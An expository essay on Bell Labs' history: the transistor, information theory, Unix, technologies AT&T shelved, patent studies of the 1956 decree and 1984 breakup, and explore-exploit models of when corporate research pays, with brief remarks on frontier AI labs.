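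I = I₀ × 10^(V / 0.06)

with V in volts and I₀ a constant, so an extra 0.06 volts multiplies the current by ten. The design depended on electrons surviving a trip through a layer full of holes, which nobody had shown to be possible. Shockley told almost no one. On February 18 John Shive, who knew nothing of the idea, reported a transistor with its contacts on opposite faces of a thin wedge of germanium, where the current had to go through the interior. Shockley then announced his design to the group. This work was exploratory too, and he had assigned it to himself.

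Kelly put Jack Morton in charge of developing the point-contact transistor and left Shockley's group in research. The device was hard to make, and its behavior varied from unit to unit. Only Western Electric seriously tried to manufacture it in quantity. PBS faults Kelly for ignoring warnings that Bardeen was unhappy under Shockley, and Bardeen left for the University of Illinois.

The junction transistor needed better crystals. Ordinary germanium consists of many small crystals, and carriers (electrons or holes) get lost at the boundaries between them. Gordon Teal, a Bell Labs chemist, thought each piece should be one large crystal, but his assigned work was on a silicon carbide component for telephone handsets. In the interview *Oral-History:Gordon K. Teal* (Teal and Goldstein, 1991), he recalls discussing this with John Little, a colleague who needed a thin germanium rod. On the bus home,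 they sketched a machine that would slowly pull a rod out of molten germanium. Two days later, on October 1, 1948, they grew their first crystals without anyone's permission.

Shockley, who headed the research group, thought Teal's unauthorized side project on crystals was unnecessary. The Computer History Museum's *1951* also reports that few people listened to Teal and that management gave him little support. Morton, the development manager, eventually paid for the equipment, in December 1948 by Teal's account and late in 1949 by Riordan and Hoddeson's. Charge carriers lasted 20 to 100 times longer in the new crystals, so they could diffuse roughly 4 to 10 times as far, since that distance grows with the square root of their lifetime. The work led to the first practical junction transistor, which Teal and Morgan Sparks made in April 1950.

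Purity also mattered, and William Pfann, a Bell Labs metallurgist, devised zone refining to improve it. A heater moves along a rod and melts one short stretch at a time, and many impurities tend to stay in the liquid. If the freezing solid keeps a tenth of the liquid's impurity concentration, one pass leaves the start of the rod with a tenth of its original impurity, and further passes remove more. Bardeen estimated that the purest germanium had about one impurity atom in 10⁸ in the late 1940s and about one in 10¹⁰ in 1956. Molten silicon reacts with its container, so in 1953 Henry Theuerer adapted the method to hold liquid silicon in place by surface tension instead.

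Ross estimates that the engineering took the industry about eight more years, and much of it happened outside Bell Labs. General Electric made the first transistor that was easy to manufacture, and Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, where he made a silicon transistor in 1954. In his 1979 talk *The Early Days of the Transistor, 1946 to 1951*, Bardeen credited part of this progress to Bell's willingness to license both patents and know-how.

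### Information theory, the microwave background and Unix

Shannon published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in the company's technical journal in 1948. No manager had asked for it. He had been thinking about the subject since before he joined the staff, worked on it largely in his own time, and built on earlier papers by two Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley. The theory measures the information in a message by how unpredictable it is. If a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each symbol carries on average

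H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a coin that always lands heads carries none. Shannon then calculated how much information a noisy channel can carry:

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the limit in bits per second, W the range of frequencies available, and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that at any rate below C, a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired. Engineers had generally assumed that reducing errors meant slowing transmission. The proof did not provide a method for constructing a practical code, and engineers needed decades to get close to the limit. The work was exploratory and about as theoretical as anything Bell Labs did, but its subject, communication, was the company's business.

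Bell Labs discovered the cosmic microwave background with a large horn-shaped antenna it had built at Holmdel, New Jersey, for satellite experiments. It then hired two radio astronomers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who wanted to use the antenna to observe the sky. In 1964 they found more noise than they could account for. Radio engineers express noise as a temperature, and theirs came to 6.7 degrees above absolute zero. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 degrees and the antenna itself for about 0.9, which left 3.5 unexplained. They pointed the antenna in other directions, measured in other seasons, taped over joints and removed a pair of pigeons, but the excess remained. In 1965, physicists at Princeton who were preparing to search for radiation left over from the early universe told them they had probably found it.

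Edward Ohm, a Bell Labs engineer, had measured a similar excess with the same antenna a few years earlier. It was within his margin of error, and his job was to test a satellite receiver, so he had little reason to pursue it. Penzias and Wilson chose their own project and had time to investigate the three-degree excess. Bell Labs had not always given astronomers this freedom. According to Invention & Technology, management barred Karl Jansky from further work on radio waves from the galaxy after he discovered them in 1932, though his supervisor later denied that anyone had stopped him.

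Unix began after Bell Labs managers withdrew from Multics in 1969. Bell Labs had been developing Multics with MIT and General Electric since 1964 as an ambitious operating system that would let many people use one computer at once, but it was running late. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and some colleagues missed Multics and asked for a machine on which to write something simpler, but management refused. Thompson found a little-used PDP-7 computer and wrote the core of a new system in about a month that summer. The group got a better computer only by promising a text-processing system for the patent department, which became the first real customer. Unix was exploratory work that its creators chose against their managers' preference and then justified with an applied purpose. The 1956 decree kept AT&T from selling it as an ordinary software business, and universities got it for little or nothing.

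### Technologies that AT&T held back or misjudged

Magnetic recording is the clearest case of suppression, and the parent company, AT&T, was responsible. Bell Labs assigned Clarence Hickman to work on it when he joined in 1930. In a letter published in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999), Hickman says he replaced the piano wire of an older machine with steel tape and got better sound at about nine inches per second, down from six feet per second. By 1934 he had an answering machine, which callers to Bell Labs used for six months. AT&T executives feared that people would say less on the telephone if they might be recorded. One wrote in 1930 that such a device would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Smithsonian Magazine reports that AT&T didn't offer customers an answering machine for another 17 years.

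Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* says that AT&T ordered an end to all research on magnetic storage and hid Hickman's results until a historian found his notebook in the 1990s. The order can't have been that complete, since Recording History's *AT&T's Response* describes a small later market for Bell Labs' tape recorders. For some years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) helped AT&T by also prohibiting other companies' answering machines.

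Picturephone, a video telephone, failed in the market, and regulation was not the cause. Bell Labs and AT&T both believed in it, and AT&T started service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month. Each picture needed about 1 million hertz of bandwidth, as much as 250 ordinary calls, so the service could not be cheap. It was also useless to a customer whose friends and business contacts had no set. AT&T had talked of a million sets by 1980 but never had more than about 500 in service. The engineers had solved the technical problem well enough, but neither they nor the company had established that people wanted a video telephone.

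Bell Labs' millimeter waveguide was a copper-lined pipe, about two inches across, designed to carry hundreds of thousands of calls on very short radio waves. It worked in a field test in New Jersey in the mid-1970s, but by then optical fiber was overtaking it. Ordinary glass in the 1960s lost around 1,000 decibels per kilometer, so essentially no light survived a kilometer. Charles Kao and George Hockham, at a British telephone laboratory, argued in 1966 that purer glass could get the loss below 20 decibels per kilometer, the level at which 1% of the light survives each kilometer. Corning, a glass company, achieved this in 1970.

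The waveguide was Bell Labs' own choice, and a reasonable one until about 1966. Part of the case for it was the traffic expected from Picturephone, a forecast that also proved wrong. Wu also lists fiber among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or was slow to market. "Slow" is the fairer description, because Bell Labs helped develop the lasers that fiber needed, and AT&T dropped the waveguide and installed fiber across the country in the 1980s.

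AT&T turned down packet switching when an outsider proposed it. A telephone call reserves a path through the network for as long as it lasts, which wastes capacity when computers send short bursts. In the early 1960s Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation proposed cutting messages into blocks that could each take any working route. AT&T's engineers told him it would not work. In the early 1970s the Defense Department's research agency looked into handing AT&T the ARPANET, the packet network that grew into the internet, but the company was not interested. The decree did not rule out a regulated data service, so the mistake was mainly the parent company's, though technical staff who had spent their careers perfecting reserved circuits shared in it.

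The FCC caused most of the delay to cellular telephony. In the late 1940s it favored television in allocating radio spectrum. It reopened the question only in the late 1960s, then spent more than a decade on it while AT&T's rivals objected to giving a monopoly another market. Commercial service began in Chicago in 1983. AT&T also underestimated the cellular business. It let the local telephone companies take the business in the 1984 breakup, and ten years later it paid more than $11 billion to re-enter it.

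Microchips were another miss. Riordan (2006), in *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip*, blames Morton, the manager who had paid for Teal's crystals. By then he was a vice president, and so intimidating that his errors went unchallenged. There was a respectable argument against putting many components on one chip. If each works with probability p, a chip with n of them works with probability pⁿ, which for p = 0.9 is 35% with ten components and almost zero with a hundred. But manufacturers elsewhere kept raising p. Around 1960, Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs finally made a practical form of Shockley's field-effect transistor by growing clean oxide on silicon. Bell Labs did little with it, while other companies turned it into the standard component of computer chips. This was still the laboratory's own error, even though early versions were unstable and AT&T depended on parts that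 lasted for decades.

### The selection problem

In most of these failures the technology worked, but somebody misjudged its value or kept it from customers. This pattern may reflect which failures people write down more than how research usually fails. Historians study projects whose technology became important, whether through Bell Labs or through somebody else, and have little reason to write about a project that nobody got to work. Few people now remember magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing data that Bell Labs invented in the 1960s and several companies sold briefly before giving it up.

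The famous cases therefore show what a laboratory like this can do, but not how often its projects succeed. Ten great inventions would be a success rate of 5% if they came from 200 exploratory projects, but 0.2% if they came from 5,000. A company deciding how much exploration to pay for needs to know the number of attempts, which the anecdotes don't include. If research employed an average of 500 people from 1925 to 1984, which is a guess, that is about 30,000 person-years of work, and even fifty major results would be one for every 600 person-years. Fisk's figure of one or two rewarding problems in a thousand was also a guess.

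Selection also affects the lessons people draw about management. Invention & Technology observes that Bell Labs can support almost any opinion about research, and the four successes above support this. Kelly picked the transistor's field years ahead, Shannon picked his own, Penzias and Wilson investigated a nuisance, and Thompson worked around a refusal. Freedom had a part in all four, but it presumably had a part in many forgotten projects too. Bell Labs filed its work under numbered cases, so a historian could use the notebooks to trace a random sample of cases from one year to their ends. The historian would learn more about how often projects succeeded than from another history of the transistor.

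Other large laboratories of the period had similarly mixed results. At General Electric, Irving Langmuir's curiosity about what happened inside light bulbs led to a better bulb and a Nobel Prize. DuPont hired Wallace Carothers for fundamental research on long molecules and got neoprene and nylon. It later lost roughly $100 million on Corfam, an artificial leather for shoes. IBM invented the hard disk and the relational database but was slow to sell the database, and in 1983 it dropped a long effort to build computers from superconducting switches. Xerox PARC produced the laser printer, which suited Xerox's copier business and made the company a great deal of money. It also produced a pioneering personal computer, which other companies exploited far better.

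These examples show that Bell Labs was not unique, and that owners of other laboratories also struggled with inventions outside their main business. But these four laboratories are famous for the same reason Bell Labs is, so they cannot be used to estimate how often industrial laboratories succeeded. The United States had well over a thousand industrial laboratories by the 1930s, and historians have never studied most of them.

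## Statistical studies of Bell Labs patents and of company science

Economists can use patent records to estimate how much other companies gained from Bell Labs' work, and whether the country would have invented more without AT&T's monopoly. Project histories can't show either. A US patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so a citation from another company's patent is a rough sign of a spillover, which is a benefit that one organization's research brings to others. The government also changed AT&T's position abruptly in 1956 and again in 1984, so economists can compare the years before and after each change.

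### The patents that the 1956 decree opened

The 1956 decree made AT&T license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) tested whether other inventors then built more on those patents. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. About 42% were most likely to be useful in telephone and telegraph equipment, and the rest were scattered across industries in which AT&T did not compete. A federal investigation in 1934 had found that AT&T used fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it then owned or controlled.

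Patents attract fewer citations as they get older, so counting citations before and after the decree would not be enough. In a 2017 working paper, the same economists therefore matched Bell patents with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They used only Bell patents from before the government sued in 1949, so AT&T could not have chosen what to patent with the case in mind. They found matches for 4,533 Bell patents, with 70,180 comparison patents in all.

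They then applied a method called difference in differences. It takes the change in citations to the Bell patents and subtracts the change in citations to the comparison patents over the same years. The remainder is the estimated effect of the decree, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. These are the averages implied by the working paper's estimates, in citations by other companies per patent per year:

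| | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Difference | −0.004 | 0.016 | +0.020 |

Citations to both groups fell, but by less for Bell's patents. If they had fallen as much as the others, each Bell patent would have received an average of 0.115 citations a year. They received 0.020 more than that, an increase of 17%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 28%. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it comes to about 940 extra citations in six years. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports an estimate of their value of up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made the citing inventions without the decree.

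The assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel holds up fairly well. Citations to them followed each other closely from 1949 to 1954. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already had patent-sharing agreements with AT&T, so free licenses gave them nothing new, and their citations to Bell patents did not rise. If Bell's technology had just become more popular, they should have cited it more too. The use of citations as a measure is more open to doubt. A company that no longer owes a royalty has less reason to play down how much it drew on Bell's work, so some of the extra citations may come from companies acknowledging that work more openly.

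### Who gained, and why telephone companies did not

Most of the increase in citations to Bell patents came from newcomers. Watzinger and colleagues counted an inventor or company as young and small if it had filed its first patent less than ten years before citing Bell and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. This group's citations to Bell patents rose by 32%, while everyone else's rose by 6%, which is too small an increase to distinguish from zero. The group made only about a third of all citations to Bell patents but accounted for about 70% of the increase.

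Before the decree, AT&T charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's sales price. Companies that licensed their own patents to AT&T in return paid lower rates, but new firms had few patents to trade. Citations to Bell patents rose among inventors with no connection to Bell. They fell among former Bell employees relative to the comparison group, so those employees did not drive the overall increase.

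Nearly all of the extra citations came from patents outside telecommunications, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Young and small firms showed no clear increase within telecommunications, the industry at issue in the government's lawsuit. A company could now use AT&T's telephone patents for free, but it had almost nobody to sell telephones to, because AT&T's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

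AT&T's own research continued. Its inventors built somewhat less on the company's old patents, but the decrease was smaller than the increase elsewhere. Bell Labs' staff doubled from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, and it filed only slightly fewer patents than the growth of other companies in the same fields would have predicted. Its researchers shifted toward technology for the telephone business, the only commercial business the decree left open to AT&T. AT&T's stock price rose relative to the market in early 1954, as the settlement took shape, and did not fall when the decree was issued. Investors presumably cared more about AT&T keeping Western Electric than about royalties.

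The working paper also gives a larger estimate of the long-run effect. In narrow fields that contained at least one of the opened patents, other companies' patenting rose by about 25% relative to similar fields without any. This estimate is less convincing than the 17% because the increase began in 1953, before AT&T offered to license everyone, so part of it probably had another cause. A large lasting effect is most likely for the transistor. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the antitrust suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

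### The effect of the 1984 breakup

The government went to court again in 1974, arguing that AT&T used its local networks to shut out rival equipment makers and long-distance carriers. Under a settlement announced in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. They became seven independent regional companies that could buy equipment from any supplier, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

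Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, again used difference in differences, but compared technical fields instead of individual patents. They compared 232 fields in which AT&T had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 other fields in the same branches of the patent classification. Patenting in the two groups moved together until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, US inventors filed 19% more patents a year in AT&T's fields than expected from the trend in the other fields, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. That amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to US inventors.

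The beneficiaries differed from those of 1956. Companies and inventors with no earlier patents accounted for 37% of the increase, and those already patenting in the same branch of technology for 51%. Many capable firms had apparently been ready to compete once AT&T's local companies could buy from them.

Patents also became more varied. The Patent Office sorts patents into narrow categories, such as separate ones for ring-shaped and star-shaped data networks. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted the categories in which anybody filed a patent in a given year. The count rose by 7.0% relative to the comparison fields, and by 8.9% when AT&T and its successors are excluded. The share of citations going to Bell patents fell by more than a third. Watzinger and Schnitzer think AT&T had been trying too few approaches. This is some of the best evidence that one large laboratory explores less widely than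 a field of competitors. It is not proof, because a patent in a new category may be a trivial variation rather than a new idea.

In the early 1980s, software also became easier to patent and a new appeals court strengthened patent owners' rights. The estimated increase is still 16% without software and data patents. Research spending also rose. In a sample of 78 companies unrelated to AT&T, those in telecommunications raised research and development spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, while comparable industries did not. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found a 15% increase in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

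Estimating the effect on AT&T itself is harder because no other company was quite like it. The economists built an artificial comparison from 49% of IBM's patent count, 40% of Kodak's and 11% of General Electric's, a mix that had tracked AT&T's count before 1982. AT&T and its successors together filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mix predicted, a drop of 24%. But they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year, those in the top tenth for their field and year, than a different mix of companies predicted, from a base of about 42. The 24% is rather uncertain because the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the same day it settled with AT&T. If that freed IBM to patent more, the comparison exaggerates AT&T's decline.

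### Bell Labs after 1984

AT&T kept Bell Labs. The seven regional companies jointly owned a new laboratory, Bellcore (Bell Communications Research), which took on some of Bell Labs' staff and did research and engineering for local networks.

Bell Labs did better in the first years after the breakup than many people had feared. According to a 1989 *Fortune* article quoted by Watzinger and Schnitzer, AT&T's annual research and development spending rose from about $2 billion at the breakup to about $2.7 billion in 1988, and about 10% of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research. Ian Ross, the laboratory's president, said ideas were reaching customers about 30% faster. Work done there between 1982 and 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honor in computer science.

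In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took most of Bell Labs. AT&T kept a smaller group of researchers as AT&T Labs, and the regional companies sold Bellcore the following year. Lucent had to pay for research from equipment sales, which collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Two years later, Alcatel-Lucent said it would stop basic physics and semiconductor research and move to work closer to its products. Nokia took over the company in 2016 and still runs Nokia Bell Labs, mainly as a laboratory for communications networks.

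Watzinger and Schnitzer's data end in 1990, so their finding that good inventions survived the breakup does not cover Lucent or anything later. The loss of telephone revenue must have made Bell Labs more vulnerable, but the crash of 2001 also hurt equipment makers that had never had a monopoly.

### The decline of science in other companies

This decline also occurred at other companies. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied 4,068 publicly traded US companies from 1980 to 2006 in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*. All of the companies did research and development and had at least one patent, and their employees wrote or co-wrote 452,297 scientific papers in that time. The economists measured research by papers and development by patents.

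Companies' participation in science fell over the period, most clearly in high-quality papers. Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programs also cut back markedly. Large firms patented more. Investors seem to have encouraged the change, because the stock market and corporate buyers came to value a company's scientific work less but still valued its patents.

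Fewer papers could simply mean more secrecy. Government surveys, which ask companies how they divide their spending, suggest that this was not the whole explanation. The share of company research and development that went to basic and applied research fell from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009. Since then it has hardly moved. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* puts research at about a fifth of the $337 billion that US businesses invested in research and development in 2018. (These figures sort spending by purpose, so they can't show how much of it was exploratory.)

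Arora and colleagues found no sign that companies' inventions had come to depend less on science, and the science their patents drew on was no older than before. Companies could apparently get science from outside more easily than before. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged universities to patent and license their discoveries, and venture capital paid for start-ups to develop them. Large companies could then license an invention or buy the start-up. Companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 73% of privately funded research and development in 1985 and 51% in 2008.

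*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) offers more direct evidence for this explanation. It found that people trained at universities help companies innovate, but that inventions from universities reduce companies' demand for in-house research. The same mechanism may help explain the rise of company laboratories. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, also by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, studied US companies in the 1920s and 1930s and found that they started doing science because their inventions increasingly needed it and American universities were behind. Large companies in industries with few competitors were especially likely to do so, since they could keep more of the benefit.

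AT&T fits that description very well. Its admirers tend to credit Kelly's management for the laboratory's science, but weak universities and a lack of rivals also gave AT&T good reasons to do the work itself. American universities are no longer weak, so a company that copied Bell Labs today would gain less from basic research in most subjects.

### Research that rivals can use

A company may also cut research because its competitors benefit from it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tested this by tracing which patents cited about 800,000 papers by company scientists between 1980 and 2015. A 2020 version of the paper describes a sample of 3,807 publicly traded US manufacturers. If a company's own patents cited its papers, the economists counted this as internal use. If another company's patents did, they gave the citation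 more weight the more the two companies sold in the same markets. Leaving out the controls, they fitted

ln(papers) = β₁ ln(own citations) + β₂ ln(rival citations)

for each company and year, using only citations to papers at least two years old. They also compared each company with itself over time, so that permanent differences between, say, a drug maker and a toolmaker would not drive the result. They found that β₁ was positive and β₂ negative. Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. The stock market showed the same pattern, placing a higher value on research that a company used itself and a lower value on research that its competitors used.

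Of the 2,781 companies that published any scientific papers, only 734 ever cited their own papers in a patent. Companies with at least one cited paper received an average of 3.9 citations a year from their own patents and 8.6 from other companies' patents. Weighting the outside citations by how directly the companies competed reduced their average to 3.1, so many of them came from companies that were not close competitors.

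The economists do not claim that these relationships are causal. For example, a promising field could lead a company and its rivals to do more research at the same time. But that would tend to hide the negative effect of rivals, and they also tried to remove such shared influences by using differences in state tax credits for research. The study's main weakness is that it measures research by published papers. A company worried about rivals may do the same research but keep it secret, which would also lower the count.

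By these results, AT&T before 1984 was close to the ideal case for company research, because it could use almost anything that improved communications and had few rivals in its main business. Frontier labs can put a better training method to use immediately, but so can direct competitors that read about it. That should discourage the labs from publishing, and perhaps from doing the work at all. Still, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which counted large technology companies' papers at major conferences, found that AI was an exception to the general decline for some years.

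### Monopoly funding and public benefit

Bell Labs owed its size and security to a monopoly, but other inventors did more after the government opened the lab's patents, and more still after it broke up the monopoly. This history partly supports both admirers and critics of Bell Labs. The Federation of American Scientists memo on rebuilding corporate research argues that AT&T gave its discoveries to the nation because a monopoly could afford to be altruistic. The patent record doesn't really support altruism, since AT&T charged royalties and licensed its patents free only as part of settling a lawsuit. But the memo is partly right, because a monopoly with regulated returns could give its patents away and carry on with research.

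The 1956 result conflicts little with admiration for Bell Labs, because telephone subscribers had already paid for the inventions and the decree let more people use them. The 1984 result is harder to reconcile with that view, because patenting in AT&T's fields increased even though the breakup removed Bell Labs' source of funding.

The strongest objection to patent counts is that they miss much of what made Bell Labs important. Shannon's information theory, the discovery of the cosmic microwave background and most of the value of Unix hardly appear in them. A minor improvement to a connector also counts as much as a founding invention, unless economists weight patents by their citations. On a plain count, companies outside AT&T filed about ten extra patents for every one that AT&T and its successors no longer filed, so the lost patents would have to be worth about ten times as much on average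 as the new ones to cancel the gain. The rise in AT&T's highly cited patents makes this unlikely for patented inventions, but it doesn't show how much science was lost that nobody would have patented.

Admirers can also reply that later entrants relied on earlier Bell research. The cellular network, digital switching and the lasers used with optical fiber all came partly from work at AT&T's laboratory, and competition could hardly have spread them in the 1980s if they had not already been developed. The fall in citations to Bell patents after the breakup suggests that newcomers depended on Bell less than this argument implies. But patent citations reflect only part of that dependence, because knowledge also spreads through papers and people. In their study of the 1956 decree, Watzinger and colleagues identified 4,477 former Bell employees who later patented for other companies and together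 had 28,569 patents.

Competition can produce new patents within a year or two, while Shannon's theory took decades to reach its full practical value. A study that ends in 1990 would therefore measure most of the early gains from freeing the market but very little of the value lost when Bell Labs later stopped doing some basic research.

The two natural experiments show that the public got more from Bell Labs' inventions when outsiders could use them and had customers to sell to. They don't show what would have happened if AT&T had faced competition from 1925 onward, so they can't settle whether the monopoly did more good than harm. A government could try to copy the 1956 arrangement by ordering today's companies to share their methods, but a company with strong rivals and no regulated returns might well respond by doing less research.

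## Theory and experiments on when exploration pays

AT&T before 1984 could use most of what its researchers found and had little to fear from rivals. A company without those advantages should presumably explore less, but patent statistics can't tell its managers how much less. Economists and management scholars treat that question as an explore-exploit trade-off, which is the choice between trying an uncertain option to learn its value and using the best option already known. (The word "exploit" is not a criticism here. Scaling a known method is one way of exploiting it.)

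### Why companies drift toward what they do well

March argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that companies that learn from experience tend to explore too little. Exploitation, such as improving an existing product, brings fairly certain returns soon, and the team that did the work can usually see what caused them. Exploration brings uncertain and often negative returns, perhaps years later and in another department. A manager who funds whatever has worked will therefore keep shifting money toward exploitation, without ever deciding to give up exploration.

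Practice then strengthens the habit. March treats performance as a combination of a method's potential and the company's skill at using it. Suppose an old method could yield 100 and the company gets 90% of that, while a new one could yield 200 but the company would start at 30%. The old method yields 90 now and the new one would yield only 60, so the company has good short-term reasons to keep using the worse method and get even better at it.

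March also simulated an organization of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. Members gradually adopt the organization's official view of each fact, and the official views gradually move toward the beliefs of members whose beliefs are more accurate overall. Learning stops once everyone agrees, even if they agree on mistakes. Organizations whose members were slow to adopt the official views ended up with more accurate beliefs, because dissenting beliefs lasted long enough for others to learn from them. When members adopted the official views quickly, moderate staff turnover helped because newcomers, who knew less on average than the people they replaced, knew different things.

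Nobody in this simulation ever checks a belief against reality, whereas laboratory researchers do so routinely. The simulation illustrates how agreement could suppress exploration, but it is not evidence that this happens in real companies.

March reviews an older idea that organizations look for alternatives mainly when their results fall short of a target. Kelly's turn to solid-state physics, after expensive work on vacuum tubes had brought little progress, fits this well. A frontier lab that behaved the same way would explore seriously only after scaling had fallen short of its targets, which would be late if new methods take years to develop.

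### A two-period example

Drifting toward exploitation is a mistake only if exploring would have produced better results. Economists study when exploring is worthwhile using "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a gambler can learn a machine's odds only by playing it. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) starts from a simple version with two periods and two methods, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. Trying the new method first can be right even if it looks worse at the start, because the company can keep using it if it succeeds and go back to the known method if it fails.

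Suppose a known method pays 1 in each period. A new method pays 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise pays 0, and one trial reveals which. A company that uses the known method throughout earns

1 + 1 = 2

A company that tries the new method first earns 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average in the first period. In the second period it uses whichever method is better, and earns 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5. Its total is

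0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25

The company gives up 0.25 in the first period and gains 0.5 in the second. Every further period would add another 0.5, so a company that expects to last longer has more reason to explore.

Manso points out that a team gains more than a lone worker, because everyone can use what one member discovers. If a company has ten groups and all of them use the known method throughout, they earn 20. If all ten try the same new method first, they earn 22.5. If one group tries it while the other nine carry on, the company earns 9.75 in the first period and 15 in the second, or 24.75 in total. One group is enough to find out whether an idea works, so a large company can do well by exploring with a small share of its staff. (This assumes that a single group can afford the trial.)

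### Competition, leakage and reliable scaling

Changing one condition at a time in the single-company example shows what can make exploration a bad bet.

Competition is dangerous when a company can't survive a failure. Suppose a failed trial drives the company out of the market with probability q, perhaps because customers leave for a rival or investors lose patience. Exploring first then yields

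2.25 − 0.75q

This is less than 2 when q exceeds 1/3. For AT&T, q was close to zero because subscribers kept paying their phone bills whether or not a research project worked.

Leakage reduces the value of a success. Suppose rivals copy the new method before the second period, so that it pays c from then on instead of 3. Exploring first yields

0.75 + (c/4 + 0.75) = 1.5 + c/4

and this is less than 2 once c is below 2. Leakage also gives each company a reason to let somebody else run the trial and then copy the result. Arora and colleagues' finding that American manufacturers published less research when rivals used it is what one would expect if c matters.

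Reliable scaling can make exploration lose even without failures or rivals. Suppose the known method will pay g in the second period, with g between 1 and 3, whether or not the company uses it now. Exploiting throughout yields 1 + g. Exploring first yields

0.75 + (0.75 + 0.75g) = 1.5 + 0.75g

and is worse once g exceeds 2. A successful discovery improves the second period by only 3 − g, so the better the known method becomes, the less there is to gain from replacing it. A scaling law gives a frontier lab a forecast of something like g, which few companies in other industries have ever had.

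The threshold for g depends heavily on where the improvement comes from. If the company must use the known method now to get better at it, as in March's account, a company that explores first and fails gets a payoff of 1 in the second period, so exploring first loses once g exceeds 1.25. But if the improvement comes from cheaper computing that helps both methods equally, a successful new method yields 3g in the second period. Exploring first then yields 0.75 + 1.5g in total, which beats 1 + g for any g of 1 or more. Sutton's advice to look for ideas that will improve as compute gets cheaper is, in effect, advice to look for such methods. Reliable scaling is therefore a strong argument against exploration only when the new method can't use the same growing supply of compute, or when scaling takes up all of the staff's attention.

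The example also favors exploration by assuming that one trial shows whether a method is good. A good idea can fail at first because of an obstacle that nobody yet understands, as Shockley's field-effect transistor did in 1945. If a good method fails its first trial with probability b and the company then gives up on it, exploring first yields 2.25 − 1.25b, which is less than 2 when b exceeds 1/5.

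Because these payoffs are invented, only the direction of each effect applies to real companies, not the thresholds. Those directions explain why people who agree about the value of new methods can disagree about whether a particular company should look for them.

### When rivals make risk worthwhile

Competition can also encourage exploration. March considers a contest that only the best performer wins, where a company can choose between steady and variable results. Only the average matters against a single rival, but a company with average results is unlikely to come first among many rivals, so it needs a chance of an exceptional result.

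Suppose every company's results follow the same bell curve, and then one of them adopts a risky strategy that doubles the spread of its results but lowers their average by half of the original standard deviation. Its chances of coming first change as follows:

| Number of rivals | Chance of winning with the usual strategy | Chance of winning with the risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
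| 4 | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% |

By the same reasoning, several independent projects may beat one well-coordinated project in a race, even though their average result is worse. This fits Watzinger and Schnitzer's finding that companies began patenting in a wider range of technical categories after the breakup of AT&T.

Whether competition discourages exploration depends on what happens to the companies that don't win. If second place still pays well and a bad year can put a company out of business, managers should stick to known methods. If the winner takes nearly everything, a company that is behind has little to lose by trying an unusual approach, and its success may force the leaders to take risks too. Competition between AI companies probably has some features of both situations.

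### Paying people to explore

A company that would gain from exploration still has to get its employees to do it. Manso models this problem. An employee can use the known method, try a new one, or do very little, and the manager sees the results but can't see how the employee got them.

Suppose a known method succeeds 70% of the time, while a new method has a 60% chance of always working and a 40% chance of never working. Over two periods, trying the new method first and returning to the known one if it fails produces 1.48 successes on average, compared with 1.40 from using the known method throughout, so the company wants an employee to try the new one. But the new method is less likely to succeed in the first period. If it also takes more effort, an employee who earns the same bonus for every success may well stay with the known method.

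The manager can do better by paying for the results that best indicate an employee explored. An early success is poor evidence of exploration because the known method produces more of them. An early failure is 1.33 times as likely with the new method as with the known one (40% against 30%), while two successes in a row are about 1.22 times as likely (60% against 49%). An early failure is therefore the better evidence in this case, and when employees are strongly tempted to stick with the known method, the manager pays them for early failure under Manso's best contract.

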